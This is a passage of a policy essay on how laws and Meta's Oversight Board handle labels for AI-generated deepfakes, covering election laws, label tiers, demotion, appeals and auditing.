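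California had serious arguments in reply. A label leaves the video up and adds only a fact about it. The law covered content that was likely to deceive people, posted by someone who knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Answering false speech with true speech, the usual remedy, may fail when a fake appears the night before an election, because people can't vote again after learning the truth. The state also compared the label to the plain facts that sellers must disclose about their products.

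Mendez accepted that protecting elections matters but found the law far too broad. He pointed to less restrictive remedies, such as counter-speech and existing defamation laws. He was right about the font rule, which made the label so prominent that it replaced the message. That objection is weaker against a small notice on a fake that nobody could recognise as a joke, and the ruling doesn't show that every such notice would fail.

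Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. In January 2025, a federal judge there declined to suspend the ban, partly because it didn't cover his obvious parodies. She didn't decide whether the ban was constitutional.

US legislators can burden less speech by limiting a label to elections and the weeks before them, but the law then depends on content, which makes courts more likely to apply the strictest review. A rule for all realistic AI content would be more neutral but would burden far more people. Meta doesn't face this problem because the First Amendment restricts the government, not a private company's own labels.

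### Two posts under each set of rules

Suppose a commercial health website publishes an AI-written article on vaccine safety that nobody has reviewed, and a political consultant uses AI to make a realistic video of a candidate admitting to taking bribes, which never happened. The consultant posts the video three weeks before the vote. Each row of the table assumes that both posts fall within that place's jurisdiction.

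| Place | Vaccine article | Candidate video |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Label | Label |
| China | Label | Label |
| India | No duty: the rules don't cover text | Label, and AI tools should block it if it is likely to deceive |
| Texas | No duty under the election law | A crime, if the aim is to deceive voters and influence the result |
| Arizona | No duty under the election law | Disclosure required |
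| California | No duty under the election laws | No duty under the two laws struck down, though a campaign committee's advertisement needs an AI notice |

Several of these answers change if the facts change slightly. The EU no longer requires a label if a competent editor checks the article and the website takes responsibility for it. A parent with no commercial interest who uses AI to write the same article for a personal blog is exempt even without that review. A voter who makes the candidate video at home is also exempt, so the EU rules for deployers don't cover one of the most dangerous fakes a voter could see. In Texas, the law applies to amateurs too, and liability depends on the voter's intent.

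The date matters only in the US. If the video appeared five weeks before the vote instead of three, it would fall outside Texas's 30-day window but still within Arizona's 90-day window. In the EU, China and India, the general rules apply the same way before and after an election.

### What fixed categories gain and miss

The consultant can work out most of these answers before posting, and a journalist or rival campaign can do the same to check whether the consultant broke the law. Under Meta's policy, the answer would depend on whether anyone escalated the video, how fast it was spreading and whether policy staff considered the moment critical. Fixed categories also remove the incentive to delay, because the duty begins when the content appears and a late review doesn't cancel it.

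Tiers written into law save less work than they seem to, however, because somebody still has to decide whether satire is evident, whether a review was substantial and whether a video would mislead the expected audience. The EU leaves these judgements initially to deployers. Some may label too much out of caution, and a dishonest deployer can call an attack video satire and wait for someone to complain.

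Fixed cutoffs also miss harmful content that falls just outside them. A fake released 31 days before a Texas election may do more damage than one released the night before, since it has a month to spread. Any particular number of days is hard to defend, as the Duterte case showed when Meta thought two months gave fact-checkers enough time and the Oversight Board disagreed. A longer window catches more fakes but restricts more ordinary political argument, which is how California ended up with half a year of restrictions around each election.

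Laws limited to certain subjects leave out entire kinds of emergencies. An election law wouldn't cover the fake bombing of Haifa or a fake video that starts a bank run. The EU's wider definition covers both if a deployer made them, but their labels would look the same as the one on the travel company's beach.

That sameness is the main drawback of the EU's approach. Its label is clearer than the one many platforms use, and the duty to add it doesn't depend on a platform's staff finding the post in time. But the EU has given up stronger wording and rarity, either of which might make people take a label more seriously. A legislature could keep the general label and add a larger one for a narrow category during a set period, as India's Election Commission did for campaign material. Such a rule might work fairly well on parties and candidates, who are easy to identify and have a reputation to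 protect, but it would do much less about a stranger with a new account.

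## Who should decide

Meta's staff can use their discretion to respond to a political crisis that lawmakers writing a fixed law would not have foreseen. Critics object to that discretion more than to any particular label, because outsiders can rarely predict or check how Meta uses it.

### The argument against open discretion

The argument has three premises:

1. A strong label affects how people receive the post that carries it.
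2. Anyone who burdens other people's speech should follow public and precise rules.
3. Meta hasn't published most of the rules it uses to judge importance.

If all three are true, Meta has a power over speech that isn't properly constrained.

The first premise holds even if a label only adds information, because the label can still burden the person who posted the content. Platforms use strong labels because they expect people to believe the post less, and in several experiments AI labels made true content less credible too. Meta also puts its verdict on the post itself, whereas people can watch a video without ever seeing a newspaper article that calls it fake. Still, the burden is lighter than removal. In the Haifa case, the Oversight Board fairly described the High Risk AI label as informational and "much less intrusive than removal". The effects that researchers have measured are small,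 and a small burden calls for less elaborate safeguards than removal would.

Meta could object to the second premise by arguing that published thresholds help people evade them. If it announced that it reviewed war videos only after 50,000 views, someone could post 20 versions of a fake and reach 800,000 people with 40,000 views each. Forgers could also dodge a published election window by posting just outside it. These are good reasons to keep some numbers and the details of how detectors work private, but not to hide the categories. If Meta announced that the arrest of a former president counts as a critical event, a forger who wanted to avoid the label would have to choose a less important subject, which would be a good result.

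A reply that is harder to answer is that importance depends on context that no rule can foresee. Nobody drafting a policy in 2024 would have listed footage of a Serbian protest with added chants for an arrested Philippine politician. But a rule can be precise enough without listing every case. Courts apply words such as "negligence" by naming the factors that matter and giving reasons that guide later cases. Meta could name a post's subject, its likely effect and the urgency of the moment as its factors, and publish its reasons whenever it relied on a new one. Staff would still use their judgement, but outsiders could object if they ignored a factor or treated two similar posts differently.

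The third premise is largely true. In March 2026 the Oversight Board found that its own decisions contained the only detailed public description of Meta's three labels. The Scottish councillor case shows how much of Meta's reasoning a poster could miss. Meta's page on the case gives one reason for refusing a label, that the video seemed intended as comedy. Meta gave the Board two more reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026): no election or crisis was imminent, and the post had received little engagement.

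Meta has unpublished criteria in other areas too. In the case of the AI-generated monk, the Oversight Board learned that reviewers still look for urgent requests when they assess charity fraud, although the public policy doesn't mention urgency. In the Duterte case, the Board thought the public policy made clear that Meta might remove a post, send it to fact-checkers or label it, but Meta doesn't publish its threshold for a label.

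Even if all three premises hold, Meta could point to other constraints. Only its policy staff can apply a High Risk label, and they do so sparingly, which guards against labelling too much. In the Kurdish, Duterte, Haifa and Scottish cases, the complaint was that Meta had left a label off, which might suggest that critics of its discretion are wrong to focus on excessive labelling.

However, the Board's procedures make that pattern likely. It hears appeals from users whose content Meta removed and from users who reported content that Meta left up. Someone whose genuine footage stays up with a mistaken High Risk label is in neither group, so Meta could apply labels wrongly without a case reaching the Board. Leaving labels off can also be partisan, if staff label the opposition's fakes and overlook the government's. The argument is therefore a good one against secret discretion, but it doesn't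 show that Meta should replace judgement with a checklist.

### The test borrowed from Article 19

The Board assesses labels with a test from human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets the requirements of legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. The treaty binds only states, but the Board applies the test to Meta because Meta has committed itself to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

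Legality requires rules that people can find, that are precise enough for them to adjust their behaviour, and that don't give "unfettered discretion" to the people who enforce them. In the Duterte case, the Oversight Board found that Meta interpreted its labelling rule more narrowly than the public wording implied. It concluded that the public rule should mention the need for a critical event and explain what counts as one. In the Haifa decision, it also criticised Meta for not publishing what the penalties are for failing to disclose AI use or when it applies them.

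A restriction must also have a legitimate aim, such as protecting the rights of others. The Board doesn't accept preventing people from being misled as a sufficient aim by itself. For fakes about elections, it relies on the right to take part in public affairs. The aim is less clear for the Haifa video. The Board named protection from imminent physical harm as a legitimate aim of Meta's misinformation policy, but it had already found that this video was unlikely to contribute to such harm. The freedom to receive information would have been a firmer basis, since the Board was rightly concerned about civilians looking for reliable news while missiles were falling.

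To be necessary and proportionate, a measure must be able to achieve its aim, be the least intrusive one that would do so, and do no more harm than the interest it protects justifies. The Board draws on a UN expert's advice that companies should first try to achieve the aim without burdening speech, then choose the least intrusive tool, and then check whether it works. The Board thought removing the Haifa video would go too far, while leaving it unlabelled would do nothing for the people it deceived. Tiered labelling applies the same reasoning across a whole platform. For example, a bold warning on a picture of a beach would fail the test because it would protect nobody.

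The last step, checking whether the tool works, is awkward for both Meta and the Board because no published experiment seems to have compared Meta's High Risk label with its plain "AI info" label. If the two reduce false belief equally, the plain one is the better choice under the test because it is less intrusive. The case for the stronger label under human rights law therefore depends on the assumption that it reduces false belief more, which Meta could check with its own data.

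### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

In its 2025 Duterte decision, the Board recommended that Meta publicly describe its labels and explain when it applies each one. Meta later promised to add to its internal guidance, but this doesn't meet the recommendation because outsiders can't read the additions.

The Haifa decision of 10 March 2026 contained seven recommendations. Three of them concerned the rules and powers behind labels:

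- Meta should write a separate Community Standard, its term for a set of content rules, for AI-generated content. The Board thought that keeping labelling rules inside the misinformation policy could confuse people, because much AI content isn't an attempt to deceive anyone.
- Meta should apply High Risk and High Risk AI labels much more often.
- Meta should explain the penalties for not disclosing AI use, including which account features it restricts and for how long.

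The other four covered detection tools, Content Credentials, marks on the output of Meta's own AI tools, and faster review of dangerous falsehoods in a crisis.

Meta replied on 8 May 2026. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair Khaled Mansour reports that Meta declined to write a separate standard. It was still assessing whether it could label more often and explain its penalties. It described three of the technical recommendations as partly implemented and said its existing crisis procedures covered the last one. Mansour calls the refusal a missed opportunity and notes that a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

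Mansour also reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021, in full or in part. That is a respectable record for an adviser whose recommendations Meta can ignore, but the figure doesn't separate large changes from small ones. By the same count, Meta had implemented four of the seven recommendations in the March decision, but none of the three about rules and powers. WITNESS is more sceptical, and accuses Meta of failing to meaningfully implement the Board's 2024 recommendations on sexual deepfakes.

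The Board's language became harsher on 17 September 2026, when it ruled on the Scottish councillor case and on an AI-generated video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. It called Meta's approach to deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations across the two cases (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta had 60 days to respond, until mid-November.

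In the Scottish case, a majority of the Oversight Board wanted Meta to allow High Risk labels in more situations, impose harsher penalties on accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and publish more data about its labels. The Board also asked Meta to prioritize user reports of AI content (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). Then, on 8 December, the Board decided the case of the AI-generated monk and again found the labelling rules unclear.

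### Whether a strong label should reduce a post's reach

The Board's members have disagreed about whether a High Risk label is enough without demotion (showing the post to fewer people). In the Haifa case, some members thought a label alone couldn't address the wider damage of wartime fakes, such as making it harder to hold governments to account. They considered it necessary and proportionate to limit the reach of such posts during armed conflicts. The Board's decision required only the label.

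By September, the Board was recommending that Meta demote posts that carry a High Risk label and add obstacles such as a warning screen that people must click through, according to Bot Mutiny, which relays a report in the Guardian. A minority of the Board thought the councillor video was a familiar kind of political satire, and that Meta should label it as AI-generated but not demote it. Another minority would have removed it, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice.

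Demoting a fake can prevent more false beliefs than labeling it. Suppose 700,000 people would see a fake video, half of them would believe it, and a strong label would change the minds of one in ten believers. The label would prevent 35,000 false beliefs, while halving the post's reach would prevent 175,000. But if the video is real, the same demotion would keep evidence from 350,000 people, while a mistaken label would still let them see it and judge for themselves.

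Demoting a labelled post also makes it harder to argue that the label is only information. The poster may never learn of the demotion, because the post looks the same to them. In the Duterte decision, the Oversight Board repeated its "deep concern" about Meta's unclear demotion rules and about people's opportunities to appeal. It had earlier criticised Meta for not telling users that it had demoted their posts after fact-checkers rated them false.

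The members who favour demotion have a good point about consistency, because a false rating from a fact-checker would have reduced the Haifa video's reach. It would be odd for Meta to treat a post more gently because its own staff had judged it especially deceptive. The best compromise is probably to allow demotion with a High Risk label only if Meta notifies the poster, gives a reason, and quickly restores the post's reach after a successful appeal. Without those conditions, demotion would considerably increase the effect of the unpublished criteria for importance.

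### Who else could decide

Meta's staff don't have to decide alone which content gets stronger labels. Policymakers often favour process-based labels because these labels avoid giving a few platforms more control over what counts as misleading, according to Leibowicz (2024), who leads work on media integrity at the Partnership on AI, in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels, But Ensuring Media Accuracy Is No Easy Task*. Tiers based on importance give platforms some of that control, unless somebody else judges what is important.

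The table gives a rough comparison of seven possible deciders.

| Decider | Speed | Knowledge of local context | Incentives | Exposure to political pressure | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform policy staff | Hours if a post reaches them, but it may never do so | Patchy | Limit costs, keep users engaged, avoid scandals | High: governments can threaten the whole business | To the platform, then occasionally to an outside board |
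| Outside board | Months | Good, with time to consult experts | Keep a reputation for independence | Moderate | Usually the last resort itself |
| Professional fact-checkers | Days, or never | Very good where they work | Be accurate, and keep the platform's support | High in repressive countries | Weak for demoted posts |
| Crowd notes | Depends on when enough users agree | Depends on who takes part | Mixed | Low from officials, high from organised groups | Other users' ratings |
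| Creators | Immediate | Often good | Views, income or influence | Varies | Rarely needed, since they label themselves |
| Regulators | Months or years | Good at home | Protect the public, but also please the government | Very high | Courts |
| Viewers, through their settings | Immediate, if a trusted source has assessed the post | Depends on whom they trust | Avoid being fooled, or avoid unwelcome news | Low | None for the poster |

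**Platform staff** have the most information about a post: who reported it, how fast it is spreading and what else the account has done. They can also label every copy at once. But their employer earns money from attention. Niamh McIntyre, a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, described this problem in a comment on the Scottish case, published on the Oversight Board's *Portal de comentários públicos* (2026). One creator in Pakistan told her team that he made $1,500 a month from a Facebook page called Britain Today, though they couldn't verify the figure. A deepfake of Prime Minister Keir Starmer praising violent immigrants had 400,000 views before she reported it. McIntyre argues that such posts also bring Meta engagement and advertising revenue.

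This doesn't prove that policy staff spare profitable fakes, and a platform full of fakes also hurts the company. But staff can face strong pressure when a powerful person shares a fake. During the war with Iran, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack happened, but forensic analysis later found that the video was probably AI-generated. Putting a High Risk label on a minister's post could harm a company much more than labeling an anonymous page's post.

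**An outside board** is better placed to resist such pressure, but it is too slow for emergencies. The Board ruled on the Haifa video 268 days after it appeared. In the Scottish case, it took 119 days from selecting the case to publishing a decision, and the video had already been online for about six months. A board is much more useful for setting precedents than for labelling posts. Its access to local knowledge also varies. Five of the six public comments on the Duterte video came from Asia-Pacific and Oceania, but of the six on the Haifa video, four came from Europe, two from the United States and none from the Middle East.

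**Professional fact-checkers** know the local context well. The news agency AFP had checked more than 30 false or misleading claims about Duterte's arrest by the time it submitted a comment to the Board. But Meta's rules leave out some of the posts that matter most. Fact-checkers can't rate politicians' opinions and speech. Posts that Meta refers to them drop out of their queue after seven days, although they can still find these posts themselves. They also depend on Meta, which has dropped them in the United States. Elsewhere they may need governments to tolerate their work. In the Philippines, officials and online trolls have attacked journalists and branded some of them communist rebels.

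**Crowd notes** let users share the decision. On X, more than 100,000 contributors could write and rate notes by the time Leibowicz was writing, and the platform showed a note once enough raters from different political sides agreed on it. This rule makes the system hard for one side to capture, which is an advantage over leaving the decision to a company's staff. It also means a note can fail because raters disagree about politics. Supporters and opponents of a war might agree that AI made a video with impossible birds in it, but they are less likely to agree that a joke about their own leader is harmless.

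Leibowicz cites promising evidence about the accuracy of notes on health and science. There is much less evidence about how well they work on AI-made content, where contributors may not know how to recognise a good fake. In Indicator's check, only a tiny share of debunked Instagram posts had notes, which suggests that accuracy isn't the main difficulty. A platform could still use notes as one reason to send a post to staff for review.

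**Creators** know best how they made a video, so it makes sense to ask them about that. They shouldn't judge whether it is dangerous, because the people with the most to hide would choose the weakest label. They could, however, tell viewers in advance that a video is satire. The Ukrainian Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law proposes a similar rule in its comment to the Oversight Board, under which satire would lose its special treatment if nothing in the post signals that the content is invented. This would keep people from excusing a convincing fake as a joke only after someone complains.

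Regulators have democratic authority and must answer to courts, but governments are often parties to the disputes that the content covers. A government that could choose the label tier for each war video could use a strong label to cast doubt on a genuine report of its own army's crimes without removing it. It is safer for regulators to set general duties, such as publishing criteria and giving reasons, and leave decisions about particular posts to others.

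**Viewers** could decide for themselves which content gets stronger labels. Leibowicz describes TrustNet, a browser extension from MIT researchers that lets people mark web content as accurate or inaccurate and shows each user the assessments of the people and organisations they trust. Users of such a system would not have to accept Meta's judgment of what is important. But a person who trusts only one party's supporters would see only their warnings, and most people would probably never open the settings, so someone would still have to choose the default for them.

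In the experiment on warning sources described earlier, warnings reduced trust in false information regardless of who issued them. Who decides should therefore depend mainly on who can judge content correctly in time and who is accountable for mistakes.

### Countries and languages

A single global rule can still treat countries unequally. During the Israel-Iran war, Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and in the Philippines, where the person who posted the Haifa video was based, but none in Iran. Internet blackouts during the war also cut people off from reliable information, and the Board cites WITNESS's finding that AI fakes quickly took its place. People without local fact-checkers were therefore among those who most needed labels.

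Countries with few fact-checkers and news organisations have a stronger case for labels, as Meta recognised in the Kurdish case, but they are less likely to get them because Meta often relies on such groups for technical evidence. In-house specialists who work in several languages would help.

View counts can also be unfair to smaller language communities. Suppose Meta reviews a post only when it reaches 50,000 views. That is one view for every 4,000 people in a language with 200 million users, but one for every 20 in a language with one million, where many voters may have seen the fake by then. A threshold based on the share of a community that has seen a post would be fairer, although Meta would have to estimate the community's size.

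The idea of a critical event has a similar bias. Staff in California can look up election dates months ahead, but someone has to recognise the importance of an arrest, a coup or a riot within hours. Mansour criticises Meta's crisis procedures on related grounds. They rely partly on lists of harmful claims that experts prepare before critical events, which he thinks helps but is too slow for conflicts that nobody predicted. Such a system is likely to work best for countries with orderly politics and a large advertising market, even if nobody at Meta intends it.

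### A possible division of labour

No single decision-maker does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. One possible arrangement, described below, is designed to let people examine the same records whether or not they trust Meta.

**The platform should write the criteria in public.** It should publish a draft, invite comments in the languages its users speak, and keep a record of every change. Regulators could require this without choosing which subjects count as important. The criteria could include whether the subject matters to people's safety, rights, health, money or vote, and whether the post could change what they do. For deepfakes of real people, the Ukrainian centre suggests asking whether a reasonable viewer could believe that the person made the statement. Urgency would determine only the order of review. Exact view counts and detector settings could stay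 confidential, as long as an auditor can see them.

**Different people would judge authenticity and importance.** Forensic specialists and fact-checkers would decide whether the content is fake and how sure they are. Policy staff who know the country would then judge its importance against the criteria and write down their reason in a sentence or two. If a label turned out to be wrong, the record would show whether the specialists had misjudged the content's authenticity or the staff had misjudged its importance. The record would also make it harder for a manager to exempt a minister's post from the label without leaving a trace.

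**Someone new should hear the appeal.** The poster, the person shown in the content and the users who reported it should all be able to appeal. In one case, a councillor reported a fake video of herself and appealed when Meta kept it up, but no human reviewed the report or the appeal. A platform reviewer who wasn't involved in the original decision should answer within a day, while the post is still spreading. An outside board would take a few difficult cases, including some about mistaken labels, which the Oversight Board's current routes for users don't seem to cover.

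Appeals against a strong label should be manageable. If a platform applied 1,000 strong labels a month and a fifth of the posters appealed, reviewers would have 200 cases. But users could file millions of appeals against the absence of a label. The platform could start with appeals from people who appear in the content, since they are few and have the most to lose, and then take other complaints in order of likely harm. The Ukrainian centre proposes a separate option for reporting AI fakes of real people, which would make such complaints easier to find.

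**An independent auditor checks the pattern of decisions.** The auditor shouldn't have helped write the criteria or decide the cases, and the platform shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss it alone. It would look for unequal treatment across parties, countries and languages instead of reopening individual decisions. Critics could use its findings to test the suspicion that Meta protects governments, and defenders could check whether forgers exploit published criteria, for example by posting more fakes just outside them.

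This arrangement would cost more than the present one and slow some decisions. Smaller platforms might reasonably share an appeals body and an auditor. Staff couldn't complete every step before labelling an urgent video, so they would sometimes have to label it first and write a fuller explanation later.

### The data an auditor would need

In the Haifa decision, the Oversight Board asked Meta to report how many High Risk and High Risk AI labels it applied in each quarter of 2026. It also asked for data on how well new detection tools perform, broken down by language, country and whether Meta's crisis protocol was active. An auditor would need considerably more:

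- the time of upload, first report, escalation and decision for every post that staff considered, with the number of views at each point;
- the source of each referral, including any request from a government, party or advertiser;
- the criterion that settled the case and the reason given, for refusals as well as labels;
- the country, language and subject of the post, and whether the poster is an official or a candidate;
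- the number of copies that the platform found, labelled and exempted;
- the number of appeals, who made them, how long they took and how many succeeded;
- a sample of posts that never reached the policy staff.

The Board told Meta that it could report the number of labels without knowing how many unlabelled posts there were. That is right as a first step, since an incomplete figure is better than none. But the number alone can't show whether a platform is fair. Suppose opposition supporters post 2,000 fakes that meet the criteria and government supporters post 500, and the platform labels 200 of the first group and 100 of the second. The label counts make the opposition look worse treated, even though the platform labelled only 10% of its supporters' fakes and 20% of those by government supporters.

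To estimate those totals, the auditor has to find fakes that the platform missed, and a simple random sample would contain very few. If one post in 10,000 meets the criteria, a random sample of 10,000 would include about one. Drawing most of the sample from posts that users reported, detectors flagged or many people saw would be more efficient. If one in 50 of those meets the criteria, 2,000 checks would find about 40, and the auditor could adjust the results for the uneven sampling. Some of the sample should still come from posts that nobody flagged, especially in languages where detectors work badly and there are few fact-checkers, because fakes in those languages are the least likely to appear in the platform's records.
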